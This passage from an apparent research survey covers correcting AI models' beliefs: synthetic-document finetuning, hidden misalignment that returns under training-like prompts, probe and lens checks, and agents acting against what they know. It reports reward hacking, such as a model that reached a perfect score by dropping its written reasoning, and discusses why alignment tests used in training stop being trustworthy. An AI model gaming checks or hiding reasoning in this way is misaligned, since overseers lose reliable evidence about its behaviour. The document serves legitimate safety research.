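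These documents described how AI systems behave, which is a less direct way to change a belief than repeatedly stating a fact. But in both studies, tests that closely resembled the documents would have been misleading. In OpenAI's experiment, the intended effect largely disappeared in realistic settings, and in Jose and Stastny's, later training produced the opposite of the intended effect.

Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that it prevented misalignment on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the one used in training. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger it. The problem was smaller when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't disappear. The inoculated models in Jose and Stastny's experiment might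 therefore still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training.

Diluting bad training data with good data had the same drawback. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples that were 20% code with hidden security flaws and 80% ordinary, helpful conversations. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they told the model to write its answer inside Python code, the figure was 22.3%. A tester who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that the good data had solved the problem.

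### When training includes the test

Sutradhar and Roger used a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF to train a model, in two stages, to believe claims placed in a tag in its prompt. One stage gave better evidence than the other.

The first stage, training on documents, produced the rise from 0.09 to 0.86 in the share of answers that relied on an unseen claim without mentioning the prompt. This stage did not reward the model for scoring well on that measure. The main weakness is that the same language model wrote both the training and test claims. After training on 4,000 claims, the share was only about 0.6 for false claims from two public datasets, compared with about 0.76 for claims from the original source.

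The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward that same behaviour, so a higher score afterwards is weaker evidence of belief. Sutradhar and Roger's failed attempts show how easily a model can score well without believing the claims. One early version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model acted on the claims 95% of the time, but on direct questions, 78 to 93% of those answers cited the prompt. In another version, the model reached a perfect score but almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning, which left fewer places for it to reveal where a claim came from.

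The final version avoided these failures, partly by rewarding normal answers to ordinary questions. A model can act on a claim while still citing the prompt as its source. After the first stage of training, a larger model with 27 billion weights acted on about 90% of the claims, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%.

### A check from inside the model

Because the reward depended only on what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models (2026)* introduced this method for finding words that a model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

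Suppose $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to them alters the activations in the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in layer $\ell$. The lens averages this table over many prompts and over all pairs of positions where $t'$ is at or after $t$:

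$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. To read a particular set of activations, researchers multiply them by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, a table $W_U$ that turns final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

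Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before this step. The result is a ranked list of words. For example, when researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither was in the prompt or the answer. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

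Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words came from a list of 50 English and Chinese words with meanings such as "false" and "mistaken". One set of readings comes from just after the model had read the claim and before it had written anything, so it doesn't depend on text that the original model would not have written itself:

| Model and claim | Average number of "false" words in the top ten |
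|---|---|
| Original model, false claim in the tag | 0.534 |
| Original model, true claim in the tag | 0.007 |
| SDF model, false claim from its own documents | 0.006 |
| SDF model, other false claims | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, false claim in the tag | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned model, true claim in the tag | 0.010 |

After training, the model showed almost no sign of treating a false claim in the tag differently from a true one. The researchers got the same result when they fitted a new lens to each trained model, which suggests that the result didn't arise because training had changed the activations too much for the lens fitted to the original model to work.

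The lens was a less reliable guide to individual claims. The model that had gone through both stages was less likely to maintain a claim after a user disagreed twice if the claim had more "false" words (a correlation of −0.37). The model that had learned only from documents showed no such relationship.

The lens is also not fully independent of the model's answers, because it measures what the model is disposed to say. The researchers who introduced it trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens during uninterrupted conversations, and the model's behaviour improved. Training a model never to voice doubt about a claim might likewise remove the doubt from the lens. This effect can't fully explain Sutradhar and Roger's result, because the "false" words disappeared before the stage that rewarded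 silence.

### Damage to other beliefs

A correction that works on its target can still make a model worse at something nobody tested. For example, Sutradhar and Roger found that models were worse at telling real things from fictional ones after SDF. They asked whether a thing was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They paired each invented name with a real one of the same kind, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy.

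The original model gave invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. For models that had learned one false claim through SDF, the average rose to 0.343, while their confidence in real things barely changed. Such a model might accept a made-up company or treaty in a user's question. For famous fictions such as Hogwarts, the probability rose only from 0.002 to 0.063.

The prompt-conditioned model gave invented things a probability of 0.116. Its training data had included documents about true claims and ordinary questions answered by the original model, which may have limited the damage. But when Sutradhar and Roger put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the lens showed an average of 1.74 "false" words in the original model and about 0.3 in the trained ones. Training the model to accept tagged claims had apparently also made it less sceptical about the rest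 of its instructions.

SDF can also reduce a model's general abilities. Højmark and Scheurer had not been tracking this, but after a reader asked about it, they ran two standard tests on some of their SDF models and found that performance had fallen. One of the models they often used also ended 2 to 10% of its answers in gibberish.

Damage can even look like success. Google DeepMind's team found that training a model on conversations without tool use sometimes made it worse at using tools. In a safety test where doing harm requires a tool, a model that has forgotten how to use it may appear to be refusing. The team also tried to teach a model to ask for clarification of vague requests. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned from them to ask every time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

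To catch such problems earlier, the team had a language model read batches of the training data and list recurring patterns, then counted how often each one occurred. One common pattern was an opening that validated the user's feelings. When the team removed examples with this pattern, the trained model used such openings in 20% of answers instead of 26%. Its score on the safety test they were watching hardly changed, so a tester relying on that score would not have noticed the habit.

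### What to keep out of training

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a simple calculation to explain why developers should save some tests for the end. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a developer might train are aligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Nine aligned and nine misaligned models would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance is still 50% if the developer discards every model that fails and tries again with another method.

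Suppose the developer makes passing the test part of training, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model will then pass, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned goes back to about 10%. The same reasoning applies to a test of whether a correction worked.

Trying again is less effective if the methods tend to fail together, as a comment on the post points out. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the available methods works and an even chance that a fifth of them do. On average, 10% still work. If none works, any model that eventually passes is misaligned. If a fifth work, a model that passes is aligned with probability

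$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

Averaging the two cases gives about 35% instead of 50%. A long series of failures before the first pass should lower the estimate further, since it suggests that none of the methods works.

Holding tests back also has a drawback, because developers can't use them to improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful in reserve. For a belief correction, the strongest candidates for reserve are measures that a model could satisfy without changing its belief, such as whether it mentions the prompt. The lens is worth keeping out of training for as long as possible, since it provides evidence that can't be found in the model's answers.

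A test made of reworded training questions isn't independent. If developers correct a model's belief about baking temperatures using recipes and textbooks, they could reserve a whole type of task for testing, such as writing software for ovens. They should also choose some unrelated questions before training starts and ask both the original and the corrected model. If they chose the questions later, they could easily pick only subjects where they expect no damage. The test should also include prompts that imitate the format of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour that appeared only with such prompts.

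Developers can also make a reserved test less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between methods. Google DeepMind's team refined its training mainly against one test, in which an auditing model adapts its approach during each conversation. The team judged that using any of its other tests this way would carry a much greater risk of overfitting, where scores rise but behaviour doesn't improve elsewhere.

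Keeping the belief tests out of training did not expose the failure that Jose and Stastny found, because the model still did well on them. Only a further round of training showed that the documents had not had the intended effect. Developers could do the same with a copy of a corrected model, by training it on something that should teach it different lessons depending on whether it holds the old beliefs or the new ones.

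## Do agents act on the beliefs they hold?

Correcting an agent's belief changes its behaviour only if the agent acts on that belief. Researchers have found many cases in which a model apparently had the right information but still chose the wrong action. This happens less often when models write out their reasoning before acting, and rewriting that reasoning usually changes the action. Editing the activations that a probe reads has changed the action in some experiments but not in others.

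### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent that moves away from its goal may be acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which was shown a whole grid as text and had to get around walls to a goal square. They used a nonlinear probe to label every cell of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. About 70% of the labels were correct, and the probe located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average.

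The researchers then worked out the best moves twice, once on the true grid and once on the decoded map, and checked each of the agent's moves against both. They call their main measure "recovery":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{moves that are wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map}}{\text{all moves that are wrong on the true grid}}$$

Suppose the goal is two cells to the agent's right, but its decoded map shows the goal on the left. If the agent steps left, the map explains the mistake, and the move counts as recovered. Recovery averaged 57.9% across grid sizes. It was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes.

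Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures came from poor beliefs about the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. If so, correcting those beliefs should prevent many of the failures.

Other results from the same experiment make this less certain. About 87% of the agent's moves were right on the true grid, but only 82.5% were right on the decoded map. If the map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, and the agent acted on them, its moves should have fitted the map better. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the true grid in the smallest grids and 61% in the largest. So the agent often acted on better information than the probe had found.

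A blurred map will also explain some mistakes by luck, which raises recovery, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Errors in the probe can lower recovery by hiding a false belief that the agent acted on. The researchers tried to allow for the blur by considering the three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The maps then accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did, but each extra position also gives a move another chance to count as right.

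### Splitting regret in two

Recovery assumes the agent has one definite map. Okcu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the earlier study, allowed for uncertainty about the map. They used the same model in the grid with the key and the locked door, and measured regret, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action.

Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and let $g$ be the value the agent places on a state. If the state is known, the regret of an action is

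$$\rho(s,a) = \max_{a'} g(T(s,a')) - g(T(s,a))$$

An uncertain agent gives each state a probability $q(s)$. Averaging $\rho$ over these probabilities gives the expected regret $\Delta$ of the action $a$ that the agent took. It splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]$$

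$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the action that is best by its own beliefs. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the amount the agent could gain on average by learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is carrying the key and a 0.4 chance that the key is still on the floor.

| Action | Value if it has the key (0.6) | Value if it doesn't (0.4) | Expected value |
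|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Go back for the key | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The agent goes back for the key, which is worth 4 in expectation. An agent that knew the true state would always get 10, so the expected regret is $10 - 4 = 6$. Going to the door would have been worth 6, so the belief-action gap is $6 - 4 = 2$. Going to the door would have reduced the gap to zero but left an expected regret of $10 - 6 = 4$, which is due to missing information.

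Only the missing information is a problem with the agent's beliefs. Telling the agent where the key is could save it up to 4, but wouldn't fix whatever made it choose the action that looked worse.

To apply the formulas, the researchers need $q$ and $g$ for a real model. They take $q$ from their probes and estimate $g$ with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to values. It assumes that the agent is more likely to take an action if it leads to a state the agent values more,

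$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp g(T(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp g(T(s,a'))}$$

and finds the values that make the observed moves most probable.

### What reasoning changed

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions. For each, they compared the model's move after reasoning with its move when they forced it to answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
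| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs had become less certain. On states not seen in training, the probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have helped by making the model represent the grid more precisely.

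The earlier study found a similar pattern. During reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a decoder trained to read the agent's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. By the end of its reasoning, the model's activations may contain less information about where things are and more about its next move.

Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. The researchers also asked the model six questions about the current state, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, along with it only 14 times. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers were correct before and after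 the switch.

In the clearest examples, the agent walked into a wall. For three such decisions, the researchers asked the model in separate runs whether the direction it had chosen was blocked, and it correctly answered yes each time. These cases show that the agent sometimes chooses a move the model can identify as blocked, but they were picked from the agent's failures, so they can't show how common this is.

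### Are the probes and inferred values right?

Someone could object that the belief-action gap is only as good as the estimates of what the agent believes and wants.

The estimated values are the weaker of the two. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A move that the estimated values fail to explain tends to count as a belief-action gap, whatever its real cause. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the values fit the model's moves better after reasoning. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so one unit of value may not mean the same thing in both.

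The agent may also pursue a goal other than its task. When Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. If training has left the agent with a tendency to seek keys, those moves are wrong for the task but may still be consistent with the agent's beliefs.

The uncertainty in the decoded beliefs $q$ may come from the probe rather than the model. The model can see the whole grid and is told in its prompt whether it has the key, so nothing about the state is hidden from it. In 15 states, the model was always right when asked which neighbouring cells were walls, while probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. If the model has information that the probe can't decode, the formula wrongly counts some of it as missing. But the model gave these answers in separate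 runs, and it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

Outright errors by the probes don't explain why the gap fell, because it still fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. The evidence from the three wall collisions doesn't depend on probes or estimated values, beyond the assumption that the agent wasn't trying to hit a wall. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that this model can have the right information available and act against it, though how much it loses by doing so is much less certain.

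### Knowing without doing

Researchers can avoid guessing an agent's values by telling it what to maximize and how. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a row of buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. A good strategy balances pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. The well-known UCB algorithm scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks each time that button is pressed. It then presses the button with the highest score, so untried buttons come first.

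The researchers told Gemma 2, a 2024 model with 27 billion weights, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58%, it made the "greedy" choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%.) The model had just written down the correct scores, so a false belief about them can't explain its choice.

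The same model did almost as well as the algorithm when the researchers made it try every button once at the start. It could choose well among options it had tried, but it didn't explore enough on its own. Training smaller versions of Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap between what they knew and what they did.

A medical example is harder to interpret. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a linear probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to separate hazardous clinical cases from harmless ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. However, AUROC isn't a detection rate, so subtracting 45.1% from it makes little sense. The probe's success also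 doesn't show that the model uses the distinction the probe found.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports the largest comparison. The researchers tested 17 fast systems, which pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. In each of 19,663 situations from household simulators, text games, customer service and other settings, they asked the systems for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had worked. Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had all these facts right.

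Such a system may still have lacked a fact that nobody asked about. Suppose it knows that it has no key and that the door is locked. That doesn't settle which way to go, because the key could be on either side. The researchers turn this into a condition that they can check without looking at any model. Take all the situations $S$ that share the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of right actions in situation $s$. The facts are sufficient only if

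$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

which means that at least one action is right in all of those situations. If no action is, a system could answer every question correctly and still have no way to tell what to do.

The researchers then generated 1,200 situations that meet this condition. Each came with an ordered list of rules, and the system had to follow the first rule that applied. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the fast systems, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It also chose the right action 99.4% of the time when given only a list of the facts. But when it had to find the facts in a history of events and apply the rules in the same step, it was right only 79.7% of the time. Adding its own answers about the facts to the prompt raised this to 95.5%. The system had almost no false beliefs to correct, but it often failed to use what it knew when it also had to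 find the facts in the history.

GPT-6.1, by contrast, chose correctly 92.8% of the time, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of the other errors followed a misreading, which correcting a belief could fix. In the simulators, the researchers checked its apparent failures to act on the facts by searching ahead for the best routes. Its action was as good as the listed answer in 34% of these cases in one simulator, 64% in another and 96% in a third.

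*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) also found that reasoning helps, in tasks that required an outside tool. It measured the share of cases in which a model knew it needed the tool but didn't use it properly, minus the share in which the model used the tool properly without knowing it needed it. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for a large Qwen3 model that answered directly and 1.96 for the version trained to reason.

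### Editing activations and editing reasoning

These comparisons can't show what caused a particular action. For that, researchers change something inside the agent and see whether it acts differently.

Arghal and colleagues ran their model on pairs of small grids in which they had moved either the agent or the goal, so that no move was best in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once changed it if the activations came from the tokens that describe the grid or from the token just before the action.

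The likely reason is that the model holds information about the grid in many places. Changing the goal's position in one layer leaves the old position in other layers and tokens, and the model can recover it from them. Edits to the Othello network's board had the same problem. Copying the activations at the grid's tokens in every layer from a run on another grid avoids it, but this amounts to showing the model the other grid, so it doesn't show that the map decoded by the probe guides the agent.

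Okcu and colleagues compared edits to activations with edits to the model's written reasoning. The activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning showed how settled the model was on a move. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Like the work on locating facts in a model's weights, this suggests that being able to read information somewhere in a model doesn't always mean that editing there is a good way to change it.

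Changing the text had a much larger effect. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, the model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original move only 0.13 to 0.17. They also tried adding a single sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. If the model had given the move it originally went on to make a probability below 0.7, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

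The comparison is somewhat unfair to the activation edits, because the added sentence is closer to an instruction than to a corrected belief about the grid. Okcu and colleagues also note that the weak results apply only to the edits they tried and don't show that the model ignores the information in those activations.

### Changing only the belief in the reasoning

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether changing an agent's stated belief is enough to change its actions. Their agents, two Qwen models with eight and nine billion weights, had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Sometimes the agents received a message that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. They could always work this out from the history.

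For each test, the researchers wrote two histories that differed only in whether a file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. They then swapped the reasoning. With the reasoning it had produced for the locked history, the eight-billion-weight model moved the locked file in none of 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. The other model did so in 41 of 104 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the model's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

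Next, they left the model's own reasoning in place and edited only the statements about the lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. This shifted the model's answer when they asked about the file, but it changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. After one edit, the reasoning read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. It seems to have followed the plan and ignored the changed fact that the plan was supposed to be based on.

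The edit may also have been too weak to change the belief completely. It missed statements such as "it's unlocked", which don't name the file. In the larger set of edited cases for the eight-billion-weight model, the typical odds the model gave to "locked" fell from about 4,000 to 1 to about 12 to 1, so it still favored "locked". The edit came after the model had made its plan, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the model had read the corrected fact before planning.

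Another test gave the models an accurate table showing where every file was and whether it was locked, but no chance to reason about it. They could answer questions about the locks almost perfectly. Yet 32% of the eight-billion-weight model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. Reasoning had evidently both established which files were locked and connected those facts to what the agent was allowed to do.

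### When changing a belief does change behaviour

The best evidence that an internal belief can control behaviour comes from a different task. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when models take back a wrong answer without being asked. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might say "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They collected such cases from three models with seven or eight billion weights and let each model continue from its answer. The models took back at most 26% of the wrong answers, although they had the knowledge to recognize all of them as wrong.

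To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to unrelated quiz questions. On the new answers, the probe predicted well whether the model would retract, but poorly whether it was right. They think the probe measures what the model believes at that moment, which can differ from what it would say if asked separately. On this account, the models mostly failed to retract because they believed their wrong answers while giving them.

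The researchers then took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong quiz answers and used it to steer the models at the last token of each answer. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "right" reduced retractions to almost zero. The quiz data didn't involve retraction, so the researchers hadn't simply found a direction for retracting answers.

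Steering changed what the models did but didn't make them more accurate. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 towards "wrong" and also made it continue its sentence, about half of its retractions were of correct answers. Finetuning on examples of when to retract worked better. Llama then took back 85% of its wrong answers on one dataset, up from 26%, and the original probe's readings matched the facts more closely. Steering in the same direction still controlled the finetuned model's retractions, which suggests that training had improved the model's beliefs and that those beliefs still affected its behaviour.

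It isn't clear why this worked when the edits in the grid failed. Yang and Jia steered several layers at once (6 to 14 in Llama) and searched for effective settings. Retracting an answer also expresses the belief that it is wrong very directly, while choosing a step in a grid takes several more stages, in which the model must combine the belief with other facts and find a route. Some of the false facts researchers have implanted through training documents also affected practical tasks, but those edits changed the weights and applied at every stage.

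Corrections in plain text have worked for agents too. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied small models doing household tasks in a text simulator, which sometimes ignored what they had just seen. One agent kept looking for a knife after finding one on the table. The researchers measured belief by asking the model about the relevant fact and comparing how strongly it favoured "yes" and "no". In 100 such cases, the models typically formed a strong false expectation after acting, and the new observation barely weakened it. Adding a description of the true state to the history corrected the measured belief and made the agents much more successful.

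This seems to conflict with the file experiments, where an accurate table had much less effect than the model's own reasoning. The difference may be that the household agents could still reason after reading the correction, whereas the file agents had to act at once. When Mouseli and Moayedi let their agents reason after a lock had changed, the results were mixed. In 122 pairs of histories, the eight-billion-weight model had followed the outdated value without reasoning, moving the file in 17 of the cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked. With reasoning, it moved the file in 4 of the locked cases and 37 of the unlocked ones. Reasoning also reduced how often the nine-billion-weight model moved locked files, from 98 of 303 cases to 7, but didn't make it any more likely to move unlocked ones.

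## Does a more accurate world model lead to better decisions?

Even when an agent acts on its beliefs, making them more accurate doesn't always improve its decisions. A perfect transition model lets a good enough planner find the best action. If the model is imperfect, where its errors lie can matter more than their average size. Language model agents have often done better after learning to predict what their actions will do, and in one experiment most of the gain came from learning the right consequences. But when researchers gave nine models a perfect simulator to consult, seven did no better with it.

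### What the theory guarantees

The theory comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a transition model from experience and uses it to choose actions. $M$ is the true transition probabilities, and $\hat{M}$ is the learned model's. $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ in the real world. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

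The simulation lemma limits how far the model's estimate of this total can be from the truth. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent version:

$$|J_{\hat{M}}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat{M}}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. $\epsilon_{\hat{M}}$ is the model's average error in the situations where the agent collected its data, measured as KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. If the estimate is off by at most $B$ for every policy, the policy that looks best in the model is at most $2B$ worse than the best policy.

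The squared term in the denominator makes this guarantee very weak over long tasks. With a discount of 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter. The model can make a mistake at each of them, and each mistake can spoil the rewards of the 100 steps that follow, which gives a factor of 10,000.

Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the model's error is 0.01, and the policy is the one that collected the data. The bound is then

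$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.99 \times 10{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.01} \approx 1{,}400$$

The total reward can never exceed 100, so even a completely wrong model couldn't misestimate it by more than 100. An error of 0.01 isn't large, because for one action in one state it means no predicted probability is off by more than about 7 percentage points. To guarantee an estimate within 10 of the truth, the error would have to be below about 0.0000005.

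The bound is so loose partly because it has to hold even when the errors fall where they do the most harm, whereas in practice they may do none.

### Small errors that matter and large ones that don't

Suppose an agent's world has 100 transitions. The agent can take a safe route that always gives a reward of 0.80, or a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.70 and otherwise nothing. Model A is accurate everywhere except on the risky route, where it predicts a 0.85 probability of success. Model B is accurate on both routes but off by 0.2 on the other 98 transitions, which neither route uses.

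| | Average error | Predicted value of the risky route | Choice | Real expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0015 | 0.85 | Risky | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.196 | 0.70 | Safe | 0.80 |

Model B's average error is about 130 times larger than Model A's, but it leads to the better choice. Correcting all 98 of Model B's mistakes wouldn't change what the agent does in this case. Lowering Model A's estimate from 0.85 to 0.79 is enough to make the agent take the safe route, although 0.79 is still too high by 0.09. The direction of the error also matters. If Model A's estimate had been 0.40, its error would have been twice as large, but the agent would have chosen correctly.

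### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. Developers usually train a transition model to make the observed next states as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The agent then uses the model to earn as much reward as it can. The training objective doesn't include reward, so it penalizes a mistake about an irrelevant transition the same way as a mistake about the risky route.

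Researchers tested how much a model's accuracy affects decisions by training 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a moving cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that better predicted expert runs tended to lead to more reward, but this relationship did not hold when the researchers measured accuracy across the whole range of possible states. In the cart task, reward also peaked and then fell during training while predictions on held-out data were still improving.

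They then tried to make a good model worse for control without reducing its accuracy. They started with a cart model whose plans earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters. These changes cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's predictions. In the run they illustrate, plans made with the two models were nearly the same except at one moment. This shows that accuracy can't guarantee good control. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models, because the researchers were looking for harmful changes.

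To address this, they gave more weight in training to transitions near an expert's path, and the agent learned the cart task from less data. But performance fell when all the training examples were very close to that path, because the controller sometimes strayed from it and the model had learned little about what would happen there. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance.

### Which errors can a model afford?

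A model that is wrong only about things that don't affect the agent's choices is as useful as the truth. The principle of value equivalence makes this precise. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, describe two models as equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they lead to the same updates when an agent calculates values. If the rewards are known and $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the model has to satisfy

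$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \hat{M}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for every state, every policy $\pi$ in the set and every value function $v$ in the set.

Suppose a door leads at random to a red room or a blue room, both equally far from the goal. The rooms have the same value, so a model can get their probabilities completely wrong and still satisfy the equation. If the agent later has to fetch something from the red room, the same error could lead it to choose the wrong door.

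Which beliefs a model can get wrong without making worse decisions depends on its tasks. As the set of tasks grows, fewer inaccurate world models lead to decisions as good as those from an accurate one. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate transition model.

Some methods go further and deliberately train a model to be inaccurate. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective, which combines the reward with a penalty for predictions that are unlikely in the real world. If $p(\tau)$ is the true probability of a sequence of events $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its reward, the best model under their simpler objective predicts it with probability

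$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')R(\tau')}$$

If a plan is equally likely to earn 3 or 1, this model gives the better result a probability of $1.5/(1.5+0.5) = 0.75$. The penalty keeps the objective from overstating the policy's prospects, and the optimism can help the agent explore. But the 0.75 is still a false belief, one that the model's training was designed to produce. Correcting it might slow the agent's learning, while leaving it could mislead another planner that used the model without the penalty.

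### Planners look for optimistic mistakes

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best result predicted by its world model, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose every available plan is really worth 0.50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the planner compares 10 plans, the highest estimate will average about 0.65. With 100 plans it will average about 0.75, and with 1,000 about 0.82. The chosen plan is still worth only 0.50, so comparing more plans makes the prediction for the chosen plan less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed.

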